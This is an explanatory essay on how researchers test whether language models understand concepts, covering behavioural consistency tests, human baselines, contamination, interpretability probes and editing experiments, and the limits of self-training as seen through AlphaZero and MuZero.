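Some of the failures would look very odd in a person. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it appeared to recognise that they don't. It also correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, but then couldn't give a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which could be any length between 5 and 9.

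The averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of the psychological ones.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might apply a concept wrongly but consistently, like the person with the 5-8-5 rule, or it might have no settled interpretation at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a fresh query, they then asked each model whether its own example was an instance of the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11 percent of cases (a reported score of 0.22, again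 doubled). GPT-4o did so in 32 percent and o3-mini in under 2 percent. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than random guessing would.

The second automated test doesn't need experts' labels for particular concepts. It begins with a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, because a model that approved every answer would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The same model then marks all the answers, and the researchers count how often its mark differs from the expected one. This happened for 31 percent of the marks, which was reported as a rate of 0.62.

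Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. If the model rejects an answer it gave as correct, either the answer or the mark was wrong. If it wrongly approves a bad answer, the error isn't counted. This makes the figure a lower bound on mistakes, but the mistakes need not concern the concept. A slip in arithmetic counts, and so does a failed attempt to plant an error, which leaves the answer correct. The figure is better evidence of unreliable marking than of misunderstood concepts, and unreliable marking is the defect that matters if a model is to grade its own training answers.

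The LessWrong post points out that the reasoning models contradicted themselves much less often about their own examples but did no better on the second test. DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 25 percent on that test, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The post doesn't explain this difference between the tests. They may require different skills, since spotting a deliberately subtle error is harder than recognising an ordinary slant rhyme.

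### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their questions to people. They print examples of failures that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would commit, but they selected those examples, so the examples don't show how often people would fail overall. The LessWrong post also questions whether a correct definition proves understanding even in people. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, and many people can write a haiku without being able to define one. If the post is right, a model that defines a concept but can't use it may be failing as people do. The post still counts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and guesses that people would be wrong less often than models.

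Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions about it correctly. The rate of understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four classifications, which they describe as a modest gain. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If errors were independent, a model with 85 percent accuracy would meet it about 19 percent of the time, and one with 91 percent accuracy about 40 percent.

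Some items are also hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One of the game theory tasks is to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Sometimes there is the further condition that no number appears twice. An economist who fully understands Pareto optimality might well need a few attempts. Difficulty of this kind does not explain the rhyme of "out" with "soft".

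The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The rates therefore don't show whether current systems would do better or worse.

Newer work on related gaps suggests that they have narrowed unevenly. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well a model judges whether an item belongs to a set of acceptable answers with how well it lists the whole set. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging in one type of problem, but GPT-5.1's lists scored 0.26 lower and Opus's 0.08 lower. On another type Opus had a gap of 0.14, and both models had a large gap on code. In a further run GPT-5.1's lists improved from 0.673 to 0.976, which left almost no gap, so its size depends heavily on how the tester runs the model.

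*TempoBench* (2025) tests separately whether models can follow a process and whether they can explain it. Frontier models worked out the steps of a process with 75 to 96 percent accuracy. When they had to pick out the conditions that a result required, no model's precision, the share of its picks that were right, went above 66.1 percent. A tester who used only the first task would have rated all of them much higher. Models that answered without extended reasoning found about 94 percent of the required conditions, but only 48 percent of what they named was required. If ten conditions were required, these models would name about twenty and get nine right, while models that reasoned at length would name about eight and get five right.

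### Taking the instructions away

A high score can also come from information that the tester didn't mean to test. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a language model, also called Centaur, on records of psychology experiments and present it as a foundation model of human cognition. The records cover over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks (Pirolli, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). Given a task description and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice, and it did so better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task.

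Liu and Ding tested whether Centaur understands the tasks by changing the instructions. They removed the instructions from the prompt or replaced them with ones that contradicted the original task, and Centaur often still predicted the choices that participants had made. If the new instruction is to give the same answer every time, a model that understood and obeyed it would stop matching the participants' choices, so continuing to match them counts against understanding in this case.

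A model can predict choices without knowing the task because the record of earlier choices contains a lot of information. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times out of ten will probably pick it again, whatever the options are. Centaur's training rewarded it for using any such pattern and did little to reward checking whether the instructions still made sense. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, whose developers train them to follow instructions. But testers can use the same method on any model, by removing a piece of information that the test supposedly requires and seeing whether the score falls.

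Pirolli objects more generally that predicting what people do doesn't explain how they do it, and he calls Centaur a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) pursues this objection for one experiment, the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two situations and the person then wins or loses something. Some people repeat whatever won last time, while others also work out how their first choice led to the win. When Centaur generates its own choices, it reproduces both groups in about the right proportions. Its average penalty for predicting real people's choices is 0.51 on the −ln *p* scale used in training, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.60, not far above a coin toss. The paper compares Centaur's output with people's, and its workings with the constraints that theories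 of human learning impose, and concludes that Centaur resembles people mostly in its output.

### Winning a debate without following it

The same debate transcript can show both how fluently a model argues and whether it understands the debate. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates for *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. People argued with ChatGPT in 10 of them and with a version of GPT-4 that followed formal debating rules in 28. In the other 13, the models argued with each other. Topics ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to the legalisation of cannabis in Britain.

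Participants rated the rule-following model's persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5. Eleven percent said it had changed their minds, compared with 3 percent for ChatGPT, but there were so few debates that this difference comes from only a few people.

Five professional annotators then went through the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were machines. They identified the arguments, judged whether each had reasons behind it and whether the reasons were relevant, scored its strength, and named a winner. De Wynter and Yuan gave the same job to four models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

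κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators find reasons behind 80 percent of arguments and a model outputs "yes" every time, the two agree 80 percent of the time, but kappa is 0. De Wynter and Yuan used a weighted form, which penalizes near misses less. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.86 on the questions about arguments. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6.

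The models too often classified an argument as having no reasons behind it, or as not being an argument at all. They were also less consistent than people, who named the side whose arguments they had scored higher overall as the winner 73 percent of the time, compared with an average of 55 percent for the models. People judged 24 percent of the debates to be draws, compared with 2 percent for GPT-4o.

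De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models persuade without understanding the debate, and they ask whether a debater needs to understand it. The published version (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) keeps that conclusion. There are two reasons to be more cautious about it. First, the models that marked the transcripts were different from the ones that debated. This was a sensible way to prevent favouritism, but it left untested whether the persuasive model could analyse its own debates. Second, GPT-4o scored 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, which is well above chance, and the annotators' agreement about who had won was only 0.41. The strongest evidence for the conclusion is the weak results on whether reasons were present, because the annotators agreed closely on that question and some of the models still got it wrong.

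### When the tester gets the comparison wrong

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a 2024 experiment in which people did better than language models at answering questions about short English statements. One item says that Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed Alice, and Mary kissed Cleo, then asks whether, in this context, anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, but a reader who supposes that Alice kissed Mary back could answer yes without misunderstanding the English. Forty percent of the items used verbs for actions that are often mutual, such as "kiss", "hug" and "greet", and both people and the weaker models made more errors on these items.

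In the original experiment, people scored 90 percent. Goldberg and colleagues suspected that the participants had looked back at the statement while answering, so they gave the same items to 120 people and let only half of the group reread. Those who could reread scored 85.2 percent and those who couldn't scored 73 percent. Falcon-180B-Chat scored 76 percent, GPT-4 scored 81 percent, and the reasoning model o1 got everything right.

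Goldberg and colleagues prefer the human score of 73 percent, because people normally hear or read a sentence once and move on. But a language model has the whole statement in its context window while it produces the answer, much like a person who can still see the page. On that view, the right human score is 85.2 percent, and people beat both of the older models. The newer o1 beats people on either score.

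The marking of the original experiment also had problems. Two people re-marked the models' longer answers and found that 25 percent had received an ungenerous or plainly wrong mark. Goldberg and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B gave the expected answer a higher probability than the other possible answer on every item. This shows that the model had the relevant information, but that helps a user who asks the question only if the model's reply is right.

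Another problem was whether the rules of grammar or people's judgements should decide the right answer. The 2024 experimenters had faulted earlier models for their judgements of seven sentences. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is grammatically correct, but people gave it an average rating of 1.44 out of 7. People's average ratings disagreed with the official answer on six of the seven sentences and matched the models' answers on five. When Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate similar sentences as a professional linguist would, it matched the official answer on five of seven. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), concludes that an apparent deficit in a model may come from the design of the task and from assumptions about people.

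### Problems that nobody has practised

None of these tests fully rules out recall from training data. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) that a model trained on much of the internet can recall answers a person would have to work out. They add that outsiders often can't check for this, because developers keep the training data secret.

One remedy is to disguise a familiar problem. In Blocksworld, a planner has to rearrange coloured blocks using a few permitted moves. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite a comparison in which people solved 78 percent of the problems and GPT-4 solved 35.6 percent with its best prompt. The experimenters then replaced words such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes, leaving the structure of the problems unchanged. GPT-4's score fell to 0 percent, or 2 percent when the prompt included one worked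 example. Models' scores also fell when other researchers changed the rules of a familiar task, for instance by asking for arithmetic in base 9.

But Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also give an example that pure repetition can't explain. After "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up the extra 1 from the two examples. They think that models extrapolate from training data in a direction set by the prompt, and that this falls short of applying knowledge to something really new. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and reasoning models have since changed the evidence.

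*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) puts newer models into invented physical worlds, where textbook physics is of limited use. A model has to infer regularities from its observations, state them and organise them into a structure. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the whole test in 3 of its 5 runs, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1 of 5. With so few runs, chance could easily explain that ranking. The models also tended to fail at different stages. Claude passed the first stage every time and lost marks later, while Gemini failed the first stage in four of its five runs.

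The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation. It places a system in small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the system has to discover both by acting. People can solve all the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent when the test came out in March. In July, the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave a score of 62.7 percent for the new model.

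Within six months, people could no longer cite the March score as proof that language models can't cope with unfamiliar problems. A higher score alone doesn't show what changed. The models may have become better at exploring and forming hypotheses in general. Developers could also practise on similar games once the format was public, even though the foundation withholds the environments it uses for scoring.

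The September score of 62.7 percent came from the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves, which treats every company's model alike. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the context window. Like the people who could look back at the statement about Mary, the model did much better when it had better access to what it had already seen. The 62.7 percent is the right score for comparing models, though the 99.9 percent is a better guide to what this model can do when its developer sets it up well. Neither run changed the model's weights, so neither score shows a lasting gain.

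### What a tester has to decide

Anyone testing a model's understanding has to deal with contamination, which occurs when the training data contains the test questions or close variants of them. The simplest solution is to write new questions, and Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Disguising old questions takes less work, but a disguise such as renaming a block "x7q" can make a problem harder for people too, so people should also be tested on the disguised version. Keeping the questions secret prevents training on them, but then outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

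For a human baseline, the tester also has to choose which people to test and under what conditions. Ordinary speakers and professional linguists would set different standards for the same seven sentences. People who may reread, take notes and try again will do better than people who may not, so the tester has to decide which conditions are closer to the model's. If the claim is about self-teaching, the most useful comparison may be with the teacher or textbook the model would replace, whose marks are usually better than an average person's.

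Consistency across tasks is the easiest thing to check, but average scores don't show it. Suppose a model scores 80 percent at defining concepts, at classifying examples and at producing them. If it fails on the same concepts every time, it can do all three tasks for 80 percent of the concepts and none for the rest. If it never fails on the same concept twice, it can do all three for only 40 percent, and a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it can use the concept. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to score all the tasks concept by concept, with enough questions on each. The game theory generation task had nine attempts per model, which leaves a standard error of up to 17 percentage points.

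## Testing whether a model has an internal representation of its subject

A behavioural test covers only the questions the tester thought of. If researchers find out how a network arrives at its answers, they have some basis for predicting how it will do on other questions. They usually look for an internal representation of the subject, such as a record of where the pieces stand in a board game, and then check whether the network relies on it.

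### Probes and interventions

The numbers that each layer of a network produces for a token are called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a fact about the input from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations **x** by learned weights **w**, sums the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

A positive score means the fact holds, and a negative score means it doesn't. The researchers train the probe on inputs where they know the answer and test it on new ones.

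If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have computed part of the result itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a sceptic's comparison with a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a suitable program could find them in its numbers. A linear probe reduces this problem because it can compute so little by itself. Probes can also detect the wrong property. If all positive examples are texts about politicians and all negative ones are about the weather, the probe may detect people in general rather than politicians in particular.

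Interventions, in which researchers change the network and observe the effect, give stronger evidence. Ablation, or switching off part of the network, shows whether performance depends on that part but not what the part represents. The most informative intervention is to edit the activations to encode a different fact. If the output changes to what would be correct given that fact, the network uses the representation in the way the researchers supposed.

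### Othello-GPT

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. In one test, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. The model still predicted legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorised.

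Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty, but the probes made many errors. More complex probes, which were small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but a sceptic could say that these probes computed the board state instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify whether each square held a disc belonging to the player about to move, a disc belonging to the opponent, or nothing, and these probes were almost always right. The model had stored the board from the point of view of the player to move, which is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both colours.

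Both teams also edited the stored board, for example by changing the colour of a disc or erasing it. The model then produced moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz treat this as the evidence that the stored board plays a causal role, and the result is hard to explain otherwise.

However, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules work well enough when few squares are left. Other researchers found that it also uses shortcuts, such as neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. Othello also has fixed rules, 64 squares and no hidden information, so success there doesn't show that a model could keep track of something like a war or a hospital ward.

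### Adding on a circle

The small network that learned to add by rotation, starting again from zero at 113 (addition modulo 113), shows what it looks like when researchers recover an entire method. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The standard formulas for adding angles then give the sine and cosine for *a* + *b*. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score that works out as:

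score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The right answer scores exactly 1.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer reliably from wrong ones. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. Suppose the network also used *k* = 40. An answer that is wrong by one scores −0.608 at that frequency, so its total is 0.39, compared with 2 for the right answer. But an answer that is wrong by three still totals 1.91. The real network combined five frequencies, which gave the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

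Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation at many points during training. They removed the parts of the network that did the trigonometry and measured its accuracy, then kept only those parts and removed everything else. The network first memorised its training sums, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Only later did a penalty the researchers had placed on large weights cause training to remove the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply as this happened. For a while, the network contained a general method but still did badly on new sums, so a tester who saw only its answers would have missed the method.

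### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can also produce excellent answers from a bad representation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced a valid route, and almost every turn they proposed was legal.

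Producing legal turns is weak evidence that a model has an internal map. In a city where drivers could turn in any direction at every junction, a model could score 100 percent without tracking its location. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two measures based on longer continuations of a route.

Sequence compression uses pairs of routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. The taxi can make the same journeys from that junction however it got there, so the model should accept the same continuations after both routes. If it accepts a continuation after only one route, it is treating the junction as two different places.

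Sequence distinction uses pairs of routes that lead to different junctions. Some series of turns will be possible from one junction but not the other, and the model should accept that series after the first route and reject it after the second. If it doesn't, it has failed to distinguish the two junctions.

In symbols, let *q*(*s*) be the junction that route *s* reaches, *T*(*s*) the continuations that are really possible from there, and *M*(*s*) the continuations that the model accepts:

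- compression: if *q*(*s*) = *q*(*t*), then *M*(*s*) = *M*(*t*)
- distinction: if *q*(*s*) ≠ *q*(*t*), then *M*(*s*) and *M*(*t*) differ where *T*(*s*) and *T*(*t*) differ

Models trained on the shortest routes did badly on both measures. They passed the compression test for only about one pair in ten, even though a probe could read the taxi's current junction from their activations about nine times in ten. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' output, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. As a result, when the researchers forced detours by replacing just 1 percent of a model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds.

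A model trained on random wandering through the same streets did much better on both measures and handled detours far better. Its training data included what happens after pointless turns, which drivers taking the shortest route never make. Likewise, an Othello model trained on random legal games matched the real game more closely than one trained on championship games. If a self-taught model trains only on good solutions, it may end up with the same gaps as the taxi models.

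These measures need only a model's outputs, so testers can apply them to commercial models whose weights are secret. That would be useful in chess, where the evidence about current models is thin. The ChessBench figures that Ostroff cited compare a version of Claude Opus with and without a list of the legal moves. A model that has the list can pick a legal move without using the board, so the 27 percent of failures that remained probably had other causes, such as answers in the wrong format. Those causes may also explain some of the failures without the list. ChessBench also supplies the position, whereas Othello-GPT had to work it out. The low score without the list therefore mostly reflects how well the model calculates legal moves from a written board, and is weak evidence about whether it can keep track of a game. A better test would give the model two move orders that lead to the same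 position and check whether it accepts the same next moves after both.

### Three tiers and a mixture

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers according to what the network connects.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description in another language or a photograph. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

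State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as which city the bridge is in, and interventions show that models recall them mainly in the layers that process each token separately. Others, such as who owns each square in Othello, change as the model reads. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The clearest example is the modular addition network, whose rule was fixed once training ended. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped during 2026, so Beckmann and Queloz's judgement that models were much weaker at finding new rules during use now seems dated.

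A model that reaches the top tier on one task may not work that way in general. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side with little central control. When a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at roughly 92, another gave its last two digits as 95 and a third gave its last digit as 5. Together they produced the right answer. Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

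In that last failure, the model makes a marking error even though it has a correct method for marking. Finding a good circuit is therefore not enough to predict how the model will judge a given answer. The researcher also has to show that the circuit determines the output in that case. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz see little sign of this in models.

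### Roles and fillers in larger models

Othello-GPT and the modular addition network were small, and each did only one task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for structure in larger, general models. They started with a problem about word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation.

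One solution is to combine each item, called a filler, with its position, called a role. Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3. Simple addition gives 4 for both "CA" and "AC". If the first position has the vector (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1), then "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3). To turn "CA" into "BA", one subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and adds 2 × (1, 0), which gives (2, 1). The general formula is:

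*E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

*f*ᵢ is a filler's vector and *r*ᵢ is its role's vector. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. *W* then stretches and rotates the result, and *b* shifts it. McCoy and colleagues trained this formula to approximate a network's vectors, replaced the network's vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the output was still right.

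They began with the vector that each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list. A separate network learned to reconstruct the words from that vector, and with suitable roles it could also reconstruct them from the formula's version of the vector. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word position worked better than roles based on syntax, so the vectors seem to store mainly word order. Because a separate network reconstructed the words, this part of the study shows that the structure is present in all seven models but not that the models use it.

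The evidence that a model uses this structure comes from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for the input throughout the network, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. They then edited parts of the structure inside the network, for example changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8. Edits of this type produced the matching answer (here −34 instead of −14) 97.8 percent of the time. When they moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, the model's output matched the altered sentence 98 percent of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 percent.

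The researchers had to choose the roles themselves, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses exactly those roles. They ruled out one alternative, that the models store a separate entry for every word in every position. The formula usually handled combinations left out of its training, such as "scientist" as a subject, far better than chance.

The structure is also imprecise. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that in one case the separate network's accuracy rose from 71 to 96 percent when it was given the formula's clean version of the vectors instead of GPT-OSS's own. A good representation of a problem also doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-OSS got only 76 percent of the syllogisms right.

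### Comparisons with the brain

Other researchers compare models' representations with people's. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) uses brain scans of 30 people reading 108 sentences. Many of the sentences shared most of their words but differed in who did what, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers calculated how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain scans and in each of eight language models, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

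Over all 5,778 pairs, five of the language models did on average no better than a baseline that simply averaged the word vectors and ignored their order. The 918 pairs with overlapping words separated the methods:

| How the sentences were represented | Correlation with brain scans | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
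| Five language models, averaged | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Word vectors sorted by role in the sentence | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The language models' vectors for role-reversed sentences were too similar. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the journal *eLife* rated the findings "valuable" and the analysis "solid".

The study is much weaker evidence that models misunderstand such sentences. People's similarity ratings had a correlation of about zero with the brain scans, so a poor match with the scans can't by itself indicate a poor grasp of meaning. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any method in the table. GPT-4 also labelled the roles for the method in the table's last row. The eight models were old or small, with Llama 3 8B among the more recent. For some of them, the researchers averaged the vectors of all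 the tokens in a sentence, which may blur information that individual tokens hold. Fodor and colleagues say that models do represent roles, and conclude only that the models don't combine roles and word meanings as the brain does.

Their sentences were also all in the active voice, so a word's role changed whenever its position did. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* uses sentences that separate the two. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles as "the lawyer saved the author" but different positions, and the same positions as "the author saved the lawyer" but different roles.

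A close match with brain activity can also mislead, because the parts of a model that most resemble the brain may not be the ones that contribute most to its answers. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. People and 17 models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers ranked each model's heads by how closely their activity resembled electrical recordings of people's brains, and separately by how much they contributed to the right answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017.

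They then removed heads in order and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. Removing the heads that contributed most to the answer did up to 42.6 percentage points more damage than random removal. Removing the most brain-like heads did at most 12.8 points more, and reaching that maximum took about twice as many removals. One group of heads attended to the odd item out, as people's eyes did, but removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random ones.

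Pinier and colleagues also found that a model can retain information but use it less. When they removed 130 heads that attend to repeated items from Llama-3.1-70B, its accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from other heads' output every time.

### What a partial representation does to a model's marks

The editing experiments refute the strong claim that language models only recombine stored text. They don't refute Searle's argument, which he applies to any program, whatever its internal workings. For self-teaching, the more useful question is which cases a representation covers, because a model can grade answers reliably only where its representation is right and actually determines the grade.

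Suppose one of the taxi models set itself trips and marked its own routes. Its marks would mostly be right on ordinary trips. But on a trip with a detour, it might choose a street that doesn't exist and then approve the route, because it would be using the same false map to produce both the route and the mark. Training on that mark would make the model more likely to use the false street again.

An average score can hide this problem. Suppose a model marks 98 percent of answers correctly where its representation is sound and 50 percent elsewhere. If the representation is sound for 90 percent of the test problems, the model marks 93 percent of answers correctly overall (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5). If self-training then moves on to stranger problems, and the representation is sound for only 40 percent of them, the figure drops to 69 percent (0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.5), even though the model hasn't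 become any worse. Self-training tends to cause this shift because a learner gains little from problems it already solves every time.

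## Where a self-training signal gets its information

One attempt to drive down the taxi model's false street would have shown that it didn't exist. For any self-training method, we can ask what provides a similar check against the real world and, if nothing does, what else could improve the model.

harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, suggested that a model could write short stories, train on the best of them and repeat. In harsimony's view, improvement would stop once the filter could no longer tell very good stories from even better ones. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, replied that the filter matters less than another question, "where is new information coming from?" A comment under *Planning in LLMs*, a post comparing language models with the Go program AlphaGo, asks "where does improvement come from?" Branwen probably wrote that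 comment too, since it makes the same argument with the same examples. It gives two possible answers. Either the learner acquires more data, and then one should ask from whom or what, or it uses computation to draw out something it already knows implicitly.

### What computation alone cannot supply

The data processing inequality makes the limit on the second answer precise. Let *W* be some facts about the world, *M* a model's weights, *R* the random numbers used in sampling, and *Y* the text that results. If *Y* depends only on *M* and *R*, and *R* has nothing to do with *W*, then

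*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. However long the model writes, its text can't reveal more about *W* than its weights already do. The same limit applies to new weights that a training program computes from *M* and *Y*. Branwen's example is French grammar. Convention fixes the gender of each noun, so a model that never got a hint of a noun's gender in training can't work it out by thinking.

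But the inequality doesn't account for the work of extracting that information, which is considerable even in chess. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so being told them adds no information in this sense, though most people would need a while to find them. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, no publicly known method could find the factors within a lifetime on existing computers. A system that got better at factoring would gain a valuable skill without learning any new facts about the world.

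### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play Go, chess and shogi, learned without any human games. Its network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability *p*, along with a prediction *v* of the game's result. AlphaZero then searches. It tries out sequences of moves, concentrating on the ones that look promising, and ends up with a share π of its search effort for each move. It picks its move according to those shares. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training reduces

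(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

for the positions in the game. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.10 but the search spent 60 percent of its effort on it. Training pushes the probability towards 0.60, so next time the network favours that move before any search begins, and the next search starts from a better guess. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the first term is 1.44, and training lowers the prediction.

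AlphaZero generates the positions and moves itself. The rules of the game determine the results without error, for as many games as the available computing power allows. As the comment under *Planning in LLMs* points out, the tree of possible games contains everything in Go, so a learner needs no outside help beyond a perfect simulator.

How much a result teaches depends on how predictable it was. If a player wins with probability *p*, the result carries

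*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.08 when *p* is 0.99. harsimony uses this idea to explain why self-play works. A learner that plays an opponent who moves at random soon wins every time, and a beginner who plays a superhuman opponent always loses, so in both cases the results stop teaching anything. A copy of the learner is always about equally strong.

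Branwen answers that a game contains more information than its result. Someone who loses a game of Go to a superhuman opponent still sees about 80 excellent moves. Naming one of the 361 points on the board takes at most 8.5 bits, so those moves could carry up to 680 bits, compared with at most 1 for the result. A learner can use this information by imitating the opponent's moves, but not by looking only at who won.

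MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches using its own learned predictions of what follows from each imagined move, rather than the rules. If it has missed a rule, it may plan around moves that don't work, like the taxi model with its false street. But MuZero also plays real games, in which a separate program applies the rules and reports the result, and training corrects the predictions that turned out wrong. Once the learned model is accurate enough, searching with it is nearly as good as searching with the real rules.

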